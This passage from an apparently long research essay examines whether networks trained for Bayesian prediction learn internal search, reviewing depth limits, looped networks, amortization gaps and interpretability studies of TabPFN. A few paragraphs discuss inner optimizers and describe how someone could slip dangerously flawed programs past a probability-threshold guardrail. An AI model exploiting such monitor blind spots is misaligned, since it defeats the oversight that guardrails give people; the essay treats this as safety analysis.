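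The construction uses 18 layers, plus two for each doubling of the number of points, so a standard transformer could handle 128 points with 32 layers and about two billion with 80. But the construction also needs a blank token for every triple of points, which means about two million blanks for 128 points and 10²⁸ for two billion. Working space would therefore limit the transformer long before depth did.

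Written reasoning also adds steps, because each new word becomes input to the next pass through the network. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, whereas looping its layers the same number of times is enough to solve both the shuffle problem and the path problem.

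Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the difference. A loop can carry out in parallel all operations that don't depend on one another, so the number of loops depends on the longest chain of dependent operations. Written reasoning performs operations one at a time, so its length depends on their total number. Their experiments gave these accuracies, in percent:

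| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a path among 32 points | 80.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic | 43.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Fewest edits between two strings | 57.3 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

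On the shuffles, accuracy was already 100 percent with six loops, and six doublings cover exactly 64 operations. Four loops did no better than two. Hubinger and colleagues described a similar obstacle to learned search, in which part of an algorithm may bring no benefit. Accuracy on the path task improved more gradually, perhaps because many connected points are only a few links apart. Xu and Sato gave the networks considerable help in training, including worked steps for written reasoning and graded exercises for some looped networks, so the results are better evidence of what such networks can compute than of what ordinary training would find.

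Written steps may have an advantage for estimating probabilities. A network can choose its written steps at random, repeat the process and average the results, much as the Explainer's procedure does with its draws. Xu and Sato prove that this can approximate some counts of solutions that no feasible number of deterministic loops can. The proof assumes that certain counting problems have fast randomized approximations but no fast deterministic ones. That assumption is open to doubt, since many theorists expect deterministic programs to imitate randomized ones with only moderately more computation.

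Their graph-colouring experiment is informative whether or not the assumption holds. The task was to sample evenly from all colourings in which linked points have different colours. Written reasoning came closer to an even spread, while the looped network concentrated its probability on a smaller set of colourings. A Bayesian predictor that concentrated its probability on too few hypotheses would be overconfident.

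More loops don't remove every limit. If the number of loops grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that many processors could solve quickly in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this probably excludes some problems that an ordinary program solves efficiently, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Inference in the worst belief networks is even harder than these problems.

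### The amortization gap

The hardness results concern what any network could compute, but the amortization gap can appear even on a query that a network has enough computation to answer well. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured this gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder models each image x as generated from hidden numbers z, and an inference network outputs an approximate posterior q over z.

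For any q, the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

log p(x) = L(q) + KL(q, exact posterior),

where L(q) is the average under q of log p(x, z) − log q(z). The divergence is never negative, so L(q) is at most log p(x), and the shortfall is the inference error. Now let q* be the best approximation to this particular posterior that the output format allows. Adding and subtracting L(q*) splits the error in two:

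log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)].

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from the output format. The second is the amortization gap, which arises because the network didn't produce the best output the format allows.

For example, suppose the exact posterior for two switches from the box gives probability 0.4 to both being up, 0.4 to both being down, and 0.1 to each of the two mismatched settings. An output format with a separate probability for each switch can't represent their tendency to match. Its closest fit is 0.5 for each switch, which leaves a divergence of 0.22, the approximation gap. If the network instead outputs 0.8 for each, the divergence is 0.36, and the additional 0.14 is the amortization gap.

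Cremer and colleagues estimated q* by optimizing the approximation separately for each image. For networks that described each hidden number by its own bell curve, the average gaps, in the same units as log loss, were:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder images, the amortization gap was larger than the approximation gap. When Cremer and colleagues trained a model with a more flexible output format on the photographs, the approximation gap fell to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. A larger inference network reduced the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. The networks were small by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps are of historical interest, but the error of any inference network can be split into the same two gaps.

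For yes-or-no questions, the approximation gap disappears because a network can output any probability between 0 and 1. All of the Predictor's error on a direct answer would then be an amortization gap. That error could come partly from limited depth, limited size or incomplete training, and splitting error into approximation and amortization gaps can't separate these causes.

### Improving one answer at a time

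One way to reduce the amortization gap is to train a network that improves answers. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) proposed this in *Iterative Amortized Inference*. Let λ stand for the numbers that describe the current approximation. In the notation of *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020), the update is

λ ← f_φ(λ, ∇_λ L),

where f is the trained network, φ its weights and ∇_λ L the direction in which changing λ would raise L fastest. The network therefore receives its current answer and information about how to improve it, and the same weights serve for every round.

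In the two-switch example, suppose a simple rule repeatedly recomputes each switch's probability from the current probability of the other. Starting from 0.8 for both, it gives 0.70, then 0.63, then 0.59, and the divergence falls from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23. Each round helps less than the one before, and the divergence approaches 0.22 but can't go below it because the output format hasn't changed. This is iterative refinement rather than search, because the process never compares rival settings of the switches.

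Larger experiments show a similar pattern. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference* (a different paper with the same main title), trained transformers to refine predictions for new tasks from examples. With one step, their method reduces to an ordinary network that predicts directly from the data. Error rates, in percent, were:

| Task | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
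|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24.9 | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 43.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, after training on ImageNet | 19.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Causal order of 20 variables, unfamiliar mechanisms | 51 | 33 | 61 |

On ImageNet, steps two to five cut error by an average of about 7.4 percentage points each, and the next five cut it by about 0.2 each. On the unfamiliar causal problems, ten steps were worse than one. The figures also overstate the benefit of computation, because each step reads a new batch of examples. The table can't show how much of the effect comes from the extra data and how much from the extra computation.

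Other recent methods refine the posterior for a single observation. *PriorGuide* (2025) uses a network that turns random noise, in many small steps, into samples from a posterior, and adds corrective steps at query time. Accuracy generally improved with more calls to the network, and the best results came from about 25 to 50 ordinary steps plus as many corrective ones as the compute budget allowed. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) proposes either running a sampler that favours explanations able to reproduce the observation, or retraining the network on simulated data that resemble the observation.

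Together, these results support the claim that iterating on an individual case improves accuracy. But people wrote the loops, as they did for the board-game programs, so the results are weaker evidence that a network would develop a loop on its own.

### How much search fits into a few layers

Fixed depth limits how many rounds of search a network can run, but a few rounds may be enough to be useful. In the earlier example, a network scored 1,000 settings of the box at once and gained about ten of the sixty bits it needed. Suppose it instead scored 125 candidates in each of eight successive rounds, and each round settled a different group of switches. It could then gain up to about seven bits per round, or about 56 in total, from the same number of evaluations. If each round took four layers, a 32-layer network could run all eight.

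This works only if the score of a partial setting indicates whether it can lead to a good full setting. It often would when the switches interact in small groups. But in a hard dinner puzzle with sixty guests, a partial list may satisfy every condition checked so far and still have no valid completion. The search would have to back up and try again many times, and eight rounds would rarely be enough. Fixed depth therefore rules out long searches with much backtracking but still allows short searches that steadily narrow the candidates.

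A well-trained network should give a cautious probability on queries it can't solve. Suppose half of a certain class of dinner puzzles have a solution and the network can't distinguish them from the rest. The exact posterior of the override is close to 0 or equal to 1 for each puzzle, but an output of 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69. A truncated search that output 0.99 or 0.01 and was right half the time would have an average loss of about 2.3. Training would therefore remove an unreliable search or reduce the weight given to its results, at least on queries common enough to affect the average loss.

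Such an answer is cautious only in that it matches the frequency among queries the network can't tell apart. Suppose one in a thousand similar-looking programs contains a dangerous flaw, and finding it takes more steps than the network has. The network would give each program a 0.001 chance of being dangerous, and a guardrail that blocked programs only above 0.01 would let them all through. These estimates are correct on average and involve no inner optimizer, but they would still be unsafe if someone could choose programs whose flaws were too hard for the network to find.

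Developers could hand hard queries to an outside search such as the Explainer, but they could also build the Predictor as a looped network. Looping would improve its accuracy on problems with long chains of dependent steps, but would remove one of the main obstacles to a long internal search. If the number of loops could vary, the network would also need a way to decide when to stop. For anyone worried about inner optimizers, a modest fixed depth combined with an outside search therefore has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

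### Measuring accuracy against depth

Researchers could test these claims directly with a twenty-switch version of the box. The switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, few enough for a computer to calculate every exact posterior in the test set. To vary the difficulty, researchers could separately lengthen the chains of switches that influence one another, enlarge the groups that interact, or make the lamp's behaviour less random. They could then train networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and the same total number of weights, and measure how far each answer was from the exact posterior.

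If four layers did as well as 32 on every kind of query, direct mappings would be enough at this scale. If the required depth grew with chain length regardless of how many settings remained plausible, the network would probably be passing information along the chains, as in the shuffle problem. Learned search would be a better explanation if extra depth helped most where a few settings fitted the data well, partial settings gave useful clues and simple refinement of the twenty probabilities did poorly. A network with too few layers should give answers close to the average across queries it couldn't distinguish. Researchers could check this by grouping queries with similar outputs.

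The experiments of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Xu and Sato already vary depth, loops and difficulty in this way, though mostly on tasks with a single correct answer. Tests with known posteriors would also show whether a network's uncertainty was appropriate. A looped network would make a useful comparison, because researchers could add rounds at test time without changing its weights. If the extra rounds improved answers only to the hard queries, that would be good evidence of iteration, but researchers would still need to examine and alter the network's intermediate results to tell refinement from search.

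## What networks trained for Bayesian prediction compute inside

Several groups have studied how networks trained to output a posterior predictive compute it from the data. Most of these networks are versions of TabPFN, a prior-fitted network that fills in an unknown column of a table using rows where that column is known. No study has found an internal search, but none was designed to detect one, and a search would hardly have helped with most of the problems that had a known exact answer.

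### How TabPFN learns

Müller and colleagues pointed out that a prior for such a network could consist of random computer code. TabPFN's prior consists of randomly generated structural causal models, which describe how variables affect one another. For each training example, a program draws a causal model, fills a table with data from it and hides the labels of some rows. The network predicts the hidden labels and is trained on the log loss. *TabClustPFN* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training used about 130 million such tables. After training, the network takes a user's own table as input in the same way.

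The interpretability studies cover several versions of TabPFN, which differ in size and design. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. Features are the columns the network predicts from.

| Version | Largest table with validated performance | Parameters (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 rows, 100 features | 26 million |
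| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 rows, 500 features | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 rows, 2,000 features | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 rows, 200 features | 53 million |

TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a list of 512 numbers. In 24 further layers, the rows with unknown labels draw information from the labelled rows through attention, the operation by which a transformer takes weighted averages of its inputs. The final step is a weighted vote. The probability of label c is

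p(c) = α₁[y₁ = c] + … + α_N[y_N = c],

where αₙ is the attention weight on labelled row n, the weights add up to one, and [yₙ = c] is 1 if row n has label c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a table records three button presses on the box with sixty switches, and the lamp lit on the first and third. If the network gives the three rows weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when predicting a new press, the predicted chance of light is 0.8.

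The vote is among rows that the user supplied. A search over hypotheses would have to generate switch settings, which the table doesn't contain. The vote alone is therefore not evidence of search, but the 24 layers before it determine how the rows are weighted and could compute almost anything.

Prior Labs also sells a "Thinking" mode, which uses extra computation on each table, and reports large gains from it. If the gains hold up, a single pass falls short of the achievable accuracy.

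### Equal accuracy from different methods

TabPFN and its competitors are about equally accurate. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, investigated whether they work in the same way. They took three transformers for tabular data and 49 classification datasets, and replaced each network's final steps with simple rules applied to its internal state. One rule was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by attention in a late layer. Another averaged the internal representations of each class and picked the class with the nearest average. The accuracies, in percent, were:

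| Network | Unmodified | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.4 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 |

TabPFN v2 predicts as if similar rows voted on the answer, while TabICLv2 predicts as if it compared each new row with the class averages. Biloš and colleagues supported the first description by making TabPFN v2 give every row equal attention in the tenth of its twelve layers. Accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, no better than always guessing the most common class. They use these rules to describe how the networks behave and don't claim that the networks compute them internally.

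In that layer, the largest attention weight averaged 0.925, so a prediction usually depended on very few rows. The network scored the rows and, in a sense, selected among them, but it didn't generate them. This is more like looking up a similar case than proposing explanations and rejecting some of them.

On small tables, a network that keeps a running summary of the data can also predict nearly as well as a transformer that compares every pair of rows. Koch, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, retrained TabPFN with a network that reads the rows one after another and updates a stored state. The version that read the rows in both directions differed from the transformer by 1.1 percent in average accuracy over 30 small datasets. Its predictions changed somewhat when the rows came in a different order, which an exact posterior's would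 not. Koch and colleagues didn't examine what the stored state contained.

### Answers that form before the last layer

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained a separate output step for every layer of six tabular networks, including three versions of TabPFN. Early layers already gave good predictions. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer, the layers after it usually compensated, but in most networks they could not compensate for skipping the first layer. The researchers also trained a small network that applied a single layer six times, and it did almost as well as an ordinary six-layer network with five times as many parameters. *LoopICL* (2026) reports that a looped network of this kind is competitive at larger scale.

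Balef and colleagues interpret their results as iterative refinement, in which each layer improves a provisional answer. The results are good evidence that successive layers do overlapping work, but weaker evidence of refinement, because a layer that makes up for a missing one could be working from the data again. Overwriting the early answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracked TabPFN-3's predictions through its 24 layers on 272 datasets. For 72 percent of queries, the predicted class had settled by the tenth layer. With an output step fitted to each layer, accuracy on 72 of the datasets averaged 82.2 percent after the third layer and 85.6 percent after the last. The later layers helped most with ambiguous queries, those with nearby rows of a different class. Either refinement or search would produce this pattern.

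TabPFN-3's predictions got worse on average when Gong and colleagues replaced its 24 layers with repeated copies of one trained layer, and also when they changed the layers' order. This shows that the layers do not all carry out the same procedure. The result is compatible with the success of looped networks, because Balef and colleagues trained their network to loop, and TabPFN-3 was not trained that way.

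Of the TabPFN studies, Gong and colleagues' comes closest to describing candidates. For each query, they measured the similarity between the query's internal representation and the average representation of each class. The gap between the two highest similarities widened mainly in the last layers. However, the classes are possible answers that the table lists in advance, and many different hypotheses about the data can favour the same class. The gap could also widen in any network that becomes more confident with depth. Gong and colleagues measured the similarities without altering them, so it is unclear whether the similarities affect the computation.

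### What probes recover and what the network uses

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a network's activations, that researchers fit to predict some quantity. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) ran TabPFN v2 on tables whose target was a·b + c. Their probes recovered the product a·b well from the middle layers and less well from the last. They interpret this as a sign that the network multiplies first and then adds.

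A simpler explanation is that the probes could recover the product because they could also recover c and the final answer from the middle layers. Since a·b equals the answer minus c, subtracting the probe for c from the probe for the answer gives a probe for the product, even if the network never computed the product as a step. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the product inside the network and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

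The same study used targets of the form αx + βy and tried to recover α and β. A probe fitted across many separate tables failed, but one succeeded when the researchers merged the tables and added a column showing which pair of coefficients applied to each row. They suspect that the successful probe relied on recognizing each row's group. TabPFN v2 may therefore store such coefficients in a different form for each table.

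Prior-fitted networks seem to represent frequency in a similar way across inputs. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, gave seven of these networks points from waves of different frequencies. For each network, a single probe recovered the frequency across separate inputs and accounted for at least 95 percent of its variation. In one network, the figure was above 99 percent after training, compared with 18 percent with random weights.

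Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the networks use this information. They ran a network on two waves and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. One network had trained only on data from decision trees, which contain no waves. In its 192-dimensional version, copying the 16 directions most closely related to frequency removed 68 percent of the squared difference between the two predictions, compared with 6 percent for 16 random directions.

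This is the best evidence in any of the TabPFN studies that a network computes a compact summary of its data and then relies on it. The study acknowledges that it doesn't establish how attention produces the summary. It also doesn't establish whether the network ever represents more than one candidate frequency at once. A harder version of the test could check this by taking measurements exactly five times a second. A wave with one cycle per second and a wave with six would then match at every measurement. The posterior should give both frequencies some probability, so researchers could check whether the network's state contains both, only one, or a meaningless average.

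Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, switched off single attention heads in TabPFN-2.5. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own weighted averages. When the target was a·b + c, the most important head was in the first of 18 layers. When the target was the square of the sum of fifty inputs, it was in the seventeenth. These two heads have the same number within their layers but separate weights, so they are different components. The paper describes them as one head whose most important layer shifts with the task.

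Switching off either head had an effect of only about 0.075 standard deviations, which suggests that the computation is spread over many components. Such experiments locate parts that matter for a task but provide little evidence about the procedure those parts carry out. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) found that information about cause and effect is concentrated in the middle layers of TabPFN v2, but this finding has the same limitation.

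### Repeated data and misplaced confidence

In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) studied TabPFN v1 as a black box, giving it tiny datasets and plotting its predictions. One dataset had a red point at −1 and a green point at +1. Copying both points up to 64 times did not visibly change the predictions, although an exact posterior would usually become more confident with more data.

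One possible explanation is that attention takes weighted averages of the rows, which don't change when every row is copied equally often. A network that relied only on such averages would predict the same chance of heads after 2 heads in 3 tosses as after 200 in 300. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the posterior predictive probabilities of heads are 0.60 and 0.67. TabPFN-3 adjusts its attention according to the number of rows, which may reduce this error.

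Copying only the red point made red more likely on its own side, as expected, but it also made green more likely on the other side. A Bayesian could justify this, because many agreeing labels suggest that labels are reliable, including the green one. But copying both points should then have raised confidence too, and it did not. McCarter leaves open whether the behaviour suits TabPFN's training data or is an accident of its design.

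These oddities are relevant to the question of search because they show that a network can deviate systematically from the posterior without any inner objective. Someone who saw only the errors might suspect a biased internal score when the actual cause was that the network lacked a count it needed.

In an appendix on TabPFN v2, McCarter reports that the model seems to learn the parity function approximately. Flipping any single input flips the parity label, so the rows most similar to a given row have the opposite label and a plain vote among neighbours would fail. Parity is therefore a promising problem for studying what the network does instead.

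### Networks with a known optimal answer

For simpler priors, researchers can compare a network with an exact Bayesian solution. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind did this for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one observation to the next. They trained the networks on prediction problems and on choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The networks behaved almost like the exact solutions. The researchers also learned mappings between the networks' internal states and those of the exact solutions, and found that each system could approximately simulate the other.

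The exact solutions to these problems keep a short summary of the evidence, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. The networks therefore shared a running summary with them. The exact solutions contain no list of competing hypotheses, so the comparison did not test whether the networks keep one.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues found something closer to a list of candidates. They trained transformers to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol each time. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. After symbol x, the new belief in state j is proportional to

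b(1) × P(j, x | 1) + b(2) × P(j, x | 2) + …,

where b(i) is the old belief in state i and P(j, x | i) is the chance of moving from i to j while emitting x. If the source never changed state, this would be the same calculation as for the three coins.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that actually occur can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the transformer's activations reproduced this fractal. The network had learned to represent how probable each hidden state was, although training rewarded it only for predicting the next symbol. An ideal observer updates the probability of every state and discards none. If the states are treated as candidates and their probabilities as scores, this is enumeration by the definitions used here, and it is practical because there are so few states.

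Grau-Moya and colleagues, also in 2024, trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. The ideal predictor for such data averages over all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. They also used easier data, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. They compared the networks' predictions with good or optimal ones but didn't examine the internal computation, so their results are not evidence for or against search.

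The easier source is another case in which a very large set of hypotheses doesn't make inference expensive. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how far back to look in each context. If the symbols are 0s and 1s and no tree looks back more than six symbols, there are about 210 billion trees. A method called context-tree weighting averages over all of them exactly. It computes a probability at each node of the largest tree from the two nodes below it:

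P(node) = ½E(node) + ½P(left)P(right),

where E(node) is the probability of the symbols seen in that context if the tree stops there. At the deepest nodes, P is simply E. The largest tree has only 127 nodes, so 127 small calculations replace a sum over 210 billion hypotheses. A network could learn something similar and would have nothing to search for.

Newer comparisons have also used priors that are easy to compute. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a trained transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator for priors containing 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions, and found the two very close. The researchers chose these cases because the exact answer takes little computation. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer also came close to the Bayesian answer, but was less accurate when the prior had more components and the data had more dimensions. That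 decline may show where direct methods become less accurate, but the experiment measured only predictions, not the network's internal computation.

### Why optimal answers do not identify the method

For the earlier coin, whose bias was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the exact probability of heads on the next flip after heads, heads, tails is 3/5, and several programs would produce that answer.

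Different programs can compute the same Bayesian prediction. Suppose a coin's bias has a uniform prior and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. The probability that the next toss is heads is then 3/5. One program computes this from the counts of heads and tails. Another keeps a single estimate, which starts at 1/2. After toss n, it moves the estimate a fraction 1/(n + 2) of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails, which gives 2/3, then 3/4, then 3/5. This resembles gradient descent, which some researchers have proposed as the way transformers learn from examples in their input. A third program lists a thousand possible biases, weights each by its likelihood and averages them, which gives 3/5 to within rounding.

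These three programs give the same predictions for every sequence of tosses, apart from rounding, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. Probes may not distinguish them either, because the number of heads affects the internal state of all three and a probe for that number could succeed on any of them. An intervention can distinguish the program that lists biases, because raising its weight on a bias of 0.8 would change its predictions, and the other two contain no such weight. Varying the number of training tasks can also help, by showing whether a network has learned a procedure that works on new tasks.

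The tabular networks TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 are a real example of the same problem. Their accuracy differs by only one percentage point, but each fails when it uses the other's output rule.

None of the three coin programs searches, and training on this prior would not favor search, because the two counts already give the exact answer. With ten hypotheses, a network can score all of them in parallel. Finding no sign of search in such networks is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with the box.

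TabPFN is more informative, because its prior contains an enormous variety of causal models and nobody can calculate its exact posterior. Lookups and compact summaries account for much of its behaviour, which supports the view that trained inference often needs no search. But TabPFN's accuracy on real tables doesn't measure how closely it approximates that posterior, and its tests may include few of the cases where the posterior is hardest to approximate.

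### The missing experiment

An experiment on learned search needs a prior whose exact posterior researchers can compute with a lot of computation, but which has too many hypotheses for a network to list. *Universal priors* has exact posteriors but at most ten hypotheses. Hülskamp and colleagues ran 24 sampling chains on every dataset, which gave them a computationally intensive standard of comparison, but they used it to measure errors in the predictions.

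A box with thirty interacting switches would meet both requirements. It has about a billion settings, so a computer that checks a billion settings a second would need about a second for each exact answer, or under three hours for 10,000 test datasets. A network limited to a billion multiplications per answer could not score every setting, because each takes many multiplications. The twenty-switch box is less suitable because it has only about a million settings, and a large network might be able to score them all.

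Researchers could pick datasets for which two settings have almost all the posterior probability, about 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose switches 1 and 2 are both up in A and both down in B. The two switches are then almost certain to match. A network that represented only a separate probability for each switch would put the chance of a match at about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the network's answers about the lamp implied a chance close to 1, it would have to represent more than the separate probabilities of the thirty switches.

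The network might still have learned a direct mapping that accounts for such links, so the next step would be to look for whole settings inside it. Researchers could use probes to recover A and B from the middle layers, and to find any settings that are present in early layers but absent later. They could then intervene on the network to test whether an internal score determines which settings remain. If it does, raising B's score should move the answers about every button towards B's predictions.

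Training networks on a box whose thirty switches each leave a separate trace in the data would make the results easier to interpret, because the posterior for that box is easy to compute. If whole settings and scores appeared only in networks trained on the interacting switches, the difficulty of the inference would be the likely cause.

The other comparison is TabClustPFN, a network by Zhao and colleagues that certainly contains candidates. It divides a dataset into clusters without being given the number of clusters. By design, it computes a separate division for each number from two to ten, and a second network turns the nine results into probabilities. If the probes and interventions could not find those nine candidates, their failure to find any in the network trained on the box would be little evidence that it has none.

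## Whether varied tasks produce a general procedure

If the argument from variety is right, a network trained on more kinds of task should rely less on stored answers and more on a method that works for all of them. Experiments on small transformers mostly confirm this. But the general methods these transformers learned were short calculations, so the experiments don't show that variety leads to search.

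### Regression with a limited number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. A task is a list of eight hidden weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. It has to predict each target from the earlier examples without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning.

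Before training, a program drew M tasks at random, and all the training data came from those M. The researchers then tested the network on new tasks and compared it with two exact Bayesian estimators. The training-task estimator assumes that only the M training tasks can occur. It averages their weight lists, each in proportion to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression assumes that any weights can occur, with a bell-curve prior. Its estimate is

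(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, σ² = 0.25, and the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 0.5 and 2. A new task has slope 1, and its examples are the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). The training-task estimator puts 99.9 percent of its weight on the slope of 0.5 and predicts 1.5 at x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 5/5.25, or 0.95, and predicts 2.9, close to the true value of 3.

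With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the training-task estimator, so it did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training on more data from the same tasks. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above the threshold, where the network handled new tasks almost optimally.

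Above the threshold, the network did worse than the training-task estimator on the training tasks and much better on new ones. The researchers call this result non-Bayesian because the loss covered only the training tasks, for which that estimator is the unique optimum. A Bayesian who knew that only the M training tasks could occur would not answer as the network did, although one who thought any weights possible would. Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the result, because the network also beat a version of the estimator in which the researchers blurred each training task by the amount that worked best on new tasks.

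The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight weights to 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the network can't have generalized by covering it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, also lowered the threshold but made the network somewhat less accurate. Both effects fit the idea that a network with less room to store answers learns a general method from fewer tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also occurs when the training tasks have more structure, and that it does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

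The number of tasks is only a rough measure of variety. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a marker appears twice and the network must repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first marker always equalled the number between the two markers, so the answer was always in the exact middle. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by copying the middle symbol, without learning the general method of finding the earlier marker and copying the next symbol.

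For a simplified one-layer transformer after a single large training step on each of its weight matrices, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the ratio

max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with ℓ irrelevant symbols in each gap. A low ratio leads to the general method and a high one to the shortcut. Ten equally common gap lengths from 1 to 10 give a ratio of 0.34, while ten from 10 to 19 give 0.14. Two training sets with equally many kinds of case can therefore lead to different methods, even though both methods are perfect on the training data.

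### A trade between accuracy and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for which strategy appears and when. They studied regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In each, they compared a transformer with a memorizing predictor M, which is exact for the D training tasks, and a general predictor G, which is exact for the distribution those tasks came from.

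They treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds for M over G is

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are the predictors' complexities. The researchers estimated the complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions. In the formula, M's share of the network's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and G's share is the rest.

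Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, M's loss is lower by 0.1, and the whole complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, η is 5 − 10 = −5, so M's share is under 1 percent. The shares are equal after 10,000 steps, and after 22,500 steps M's share is over 99 percent. The network first generalizes and then memorizes. Adding tasks gives M more to store and usually narrows its advantage in loss. If the complexity term rose to 20 and the advantage fell to 0.05, the shares would not be equal until 160,000 steps, and an experiment might end before then.

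Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 sets of experiments with 11 training runs each. In regression, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average. Across the three problems, its estimate of M's share correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the network was to M rather than G. It also correctly predicted that the time to the crossover would grow faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β and memorized more, which suggests that they penalize complexity less.

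The formula requires both strategies to be specified in advance, so it can't predict whether a different one, such as search, will appear. The complexity estimate is also rough. In three sets of classification experiments, it failed until the researchers multiplied the general predictor's estimated size by five.

On this account, Raventós and colleagues' network was approximately Bayesian after all, given a prior that favours simple predictors. The two groups also disagree about whether generalization lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues measured their network's distance to both predictors and found that, with 256 or 512 tasks, it approached both, but M faster. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) presents a theory of networks that learn from documents with hidden topics, and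 likewise derives a temporary general phase that lasts longer with more topics.

This dispute matters little for a prior-fitted network whose simulator draws a new task for every dataset, because the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. It matters more for the Predictor, which learns from a limited amount of human writing.

### Which circuit forms first

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The general method uses a circuit called an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and average what followed them. The memorizing method identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities.

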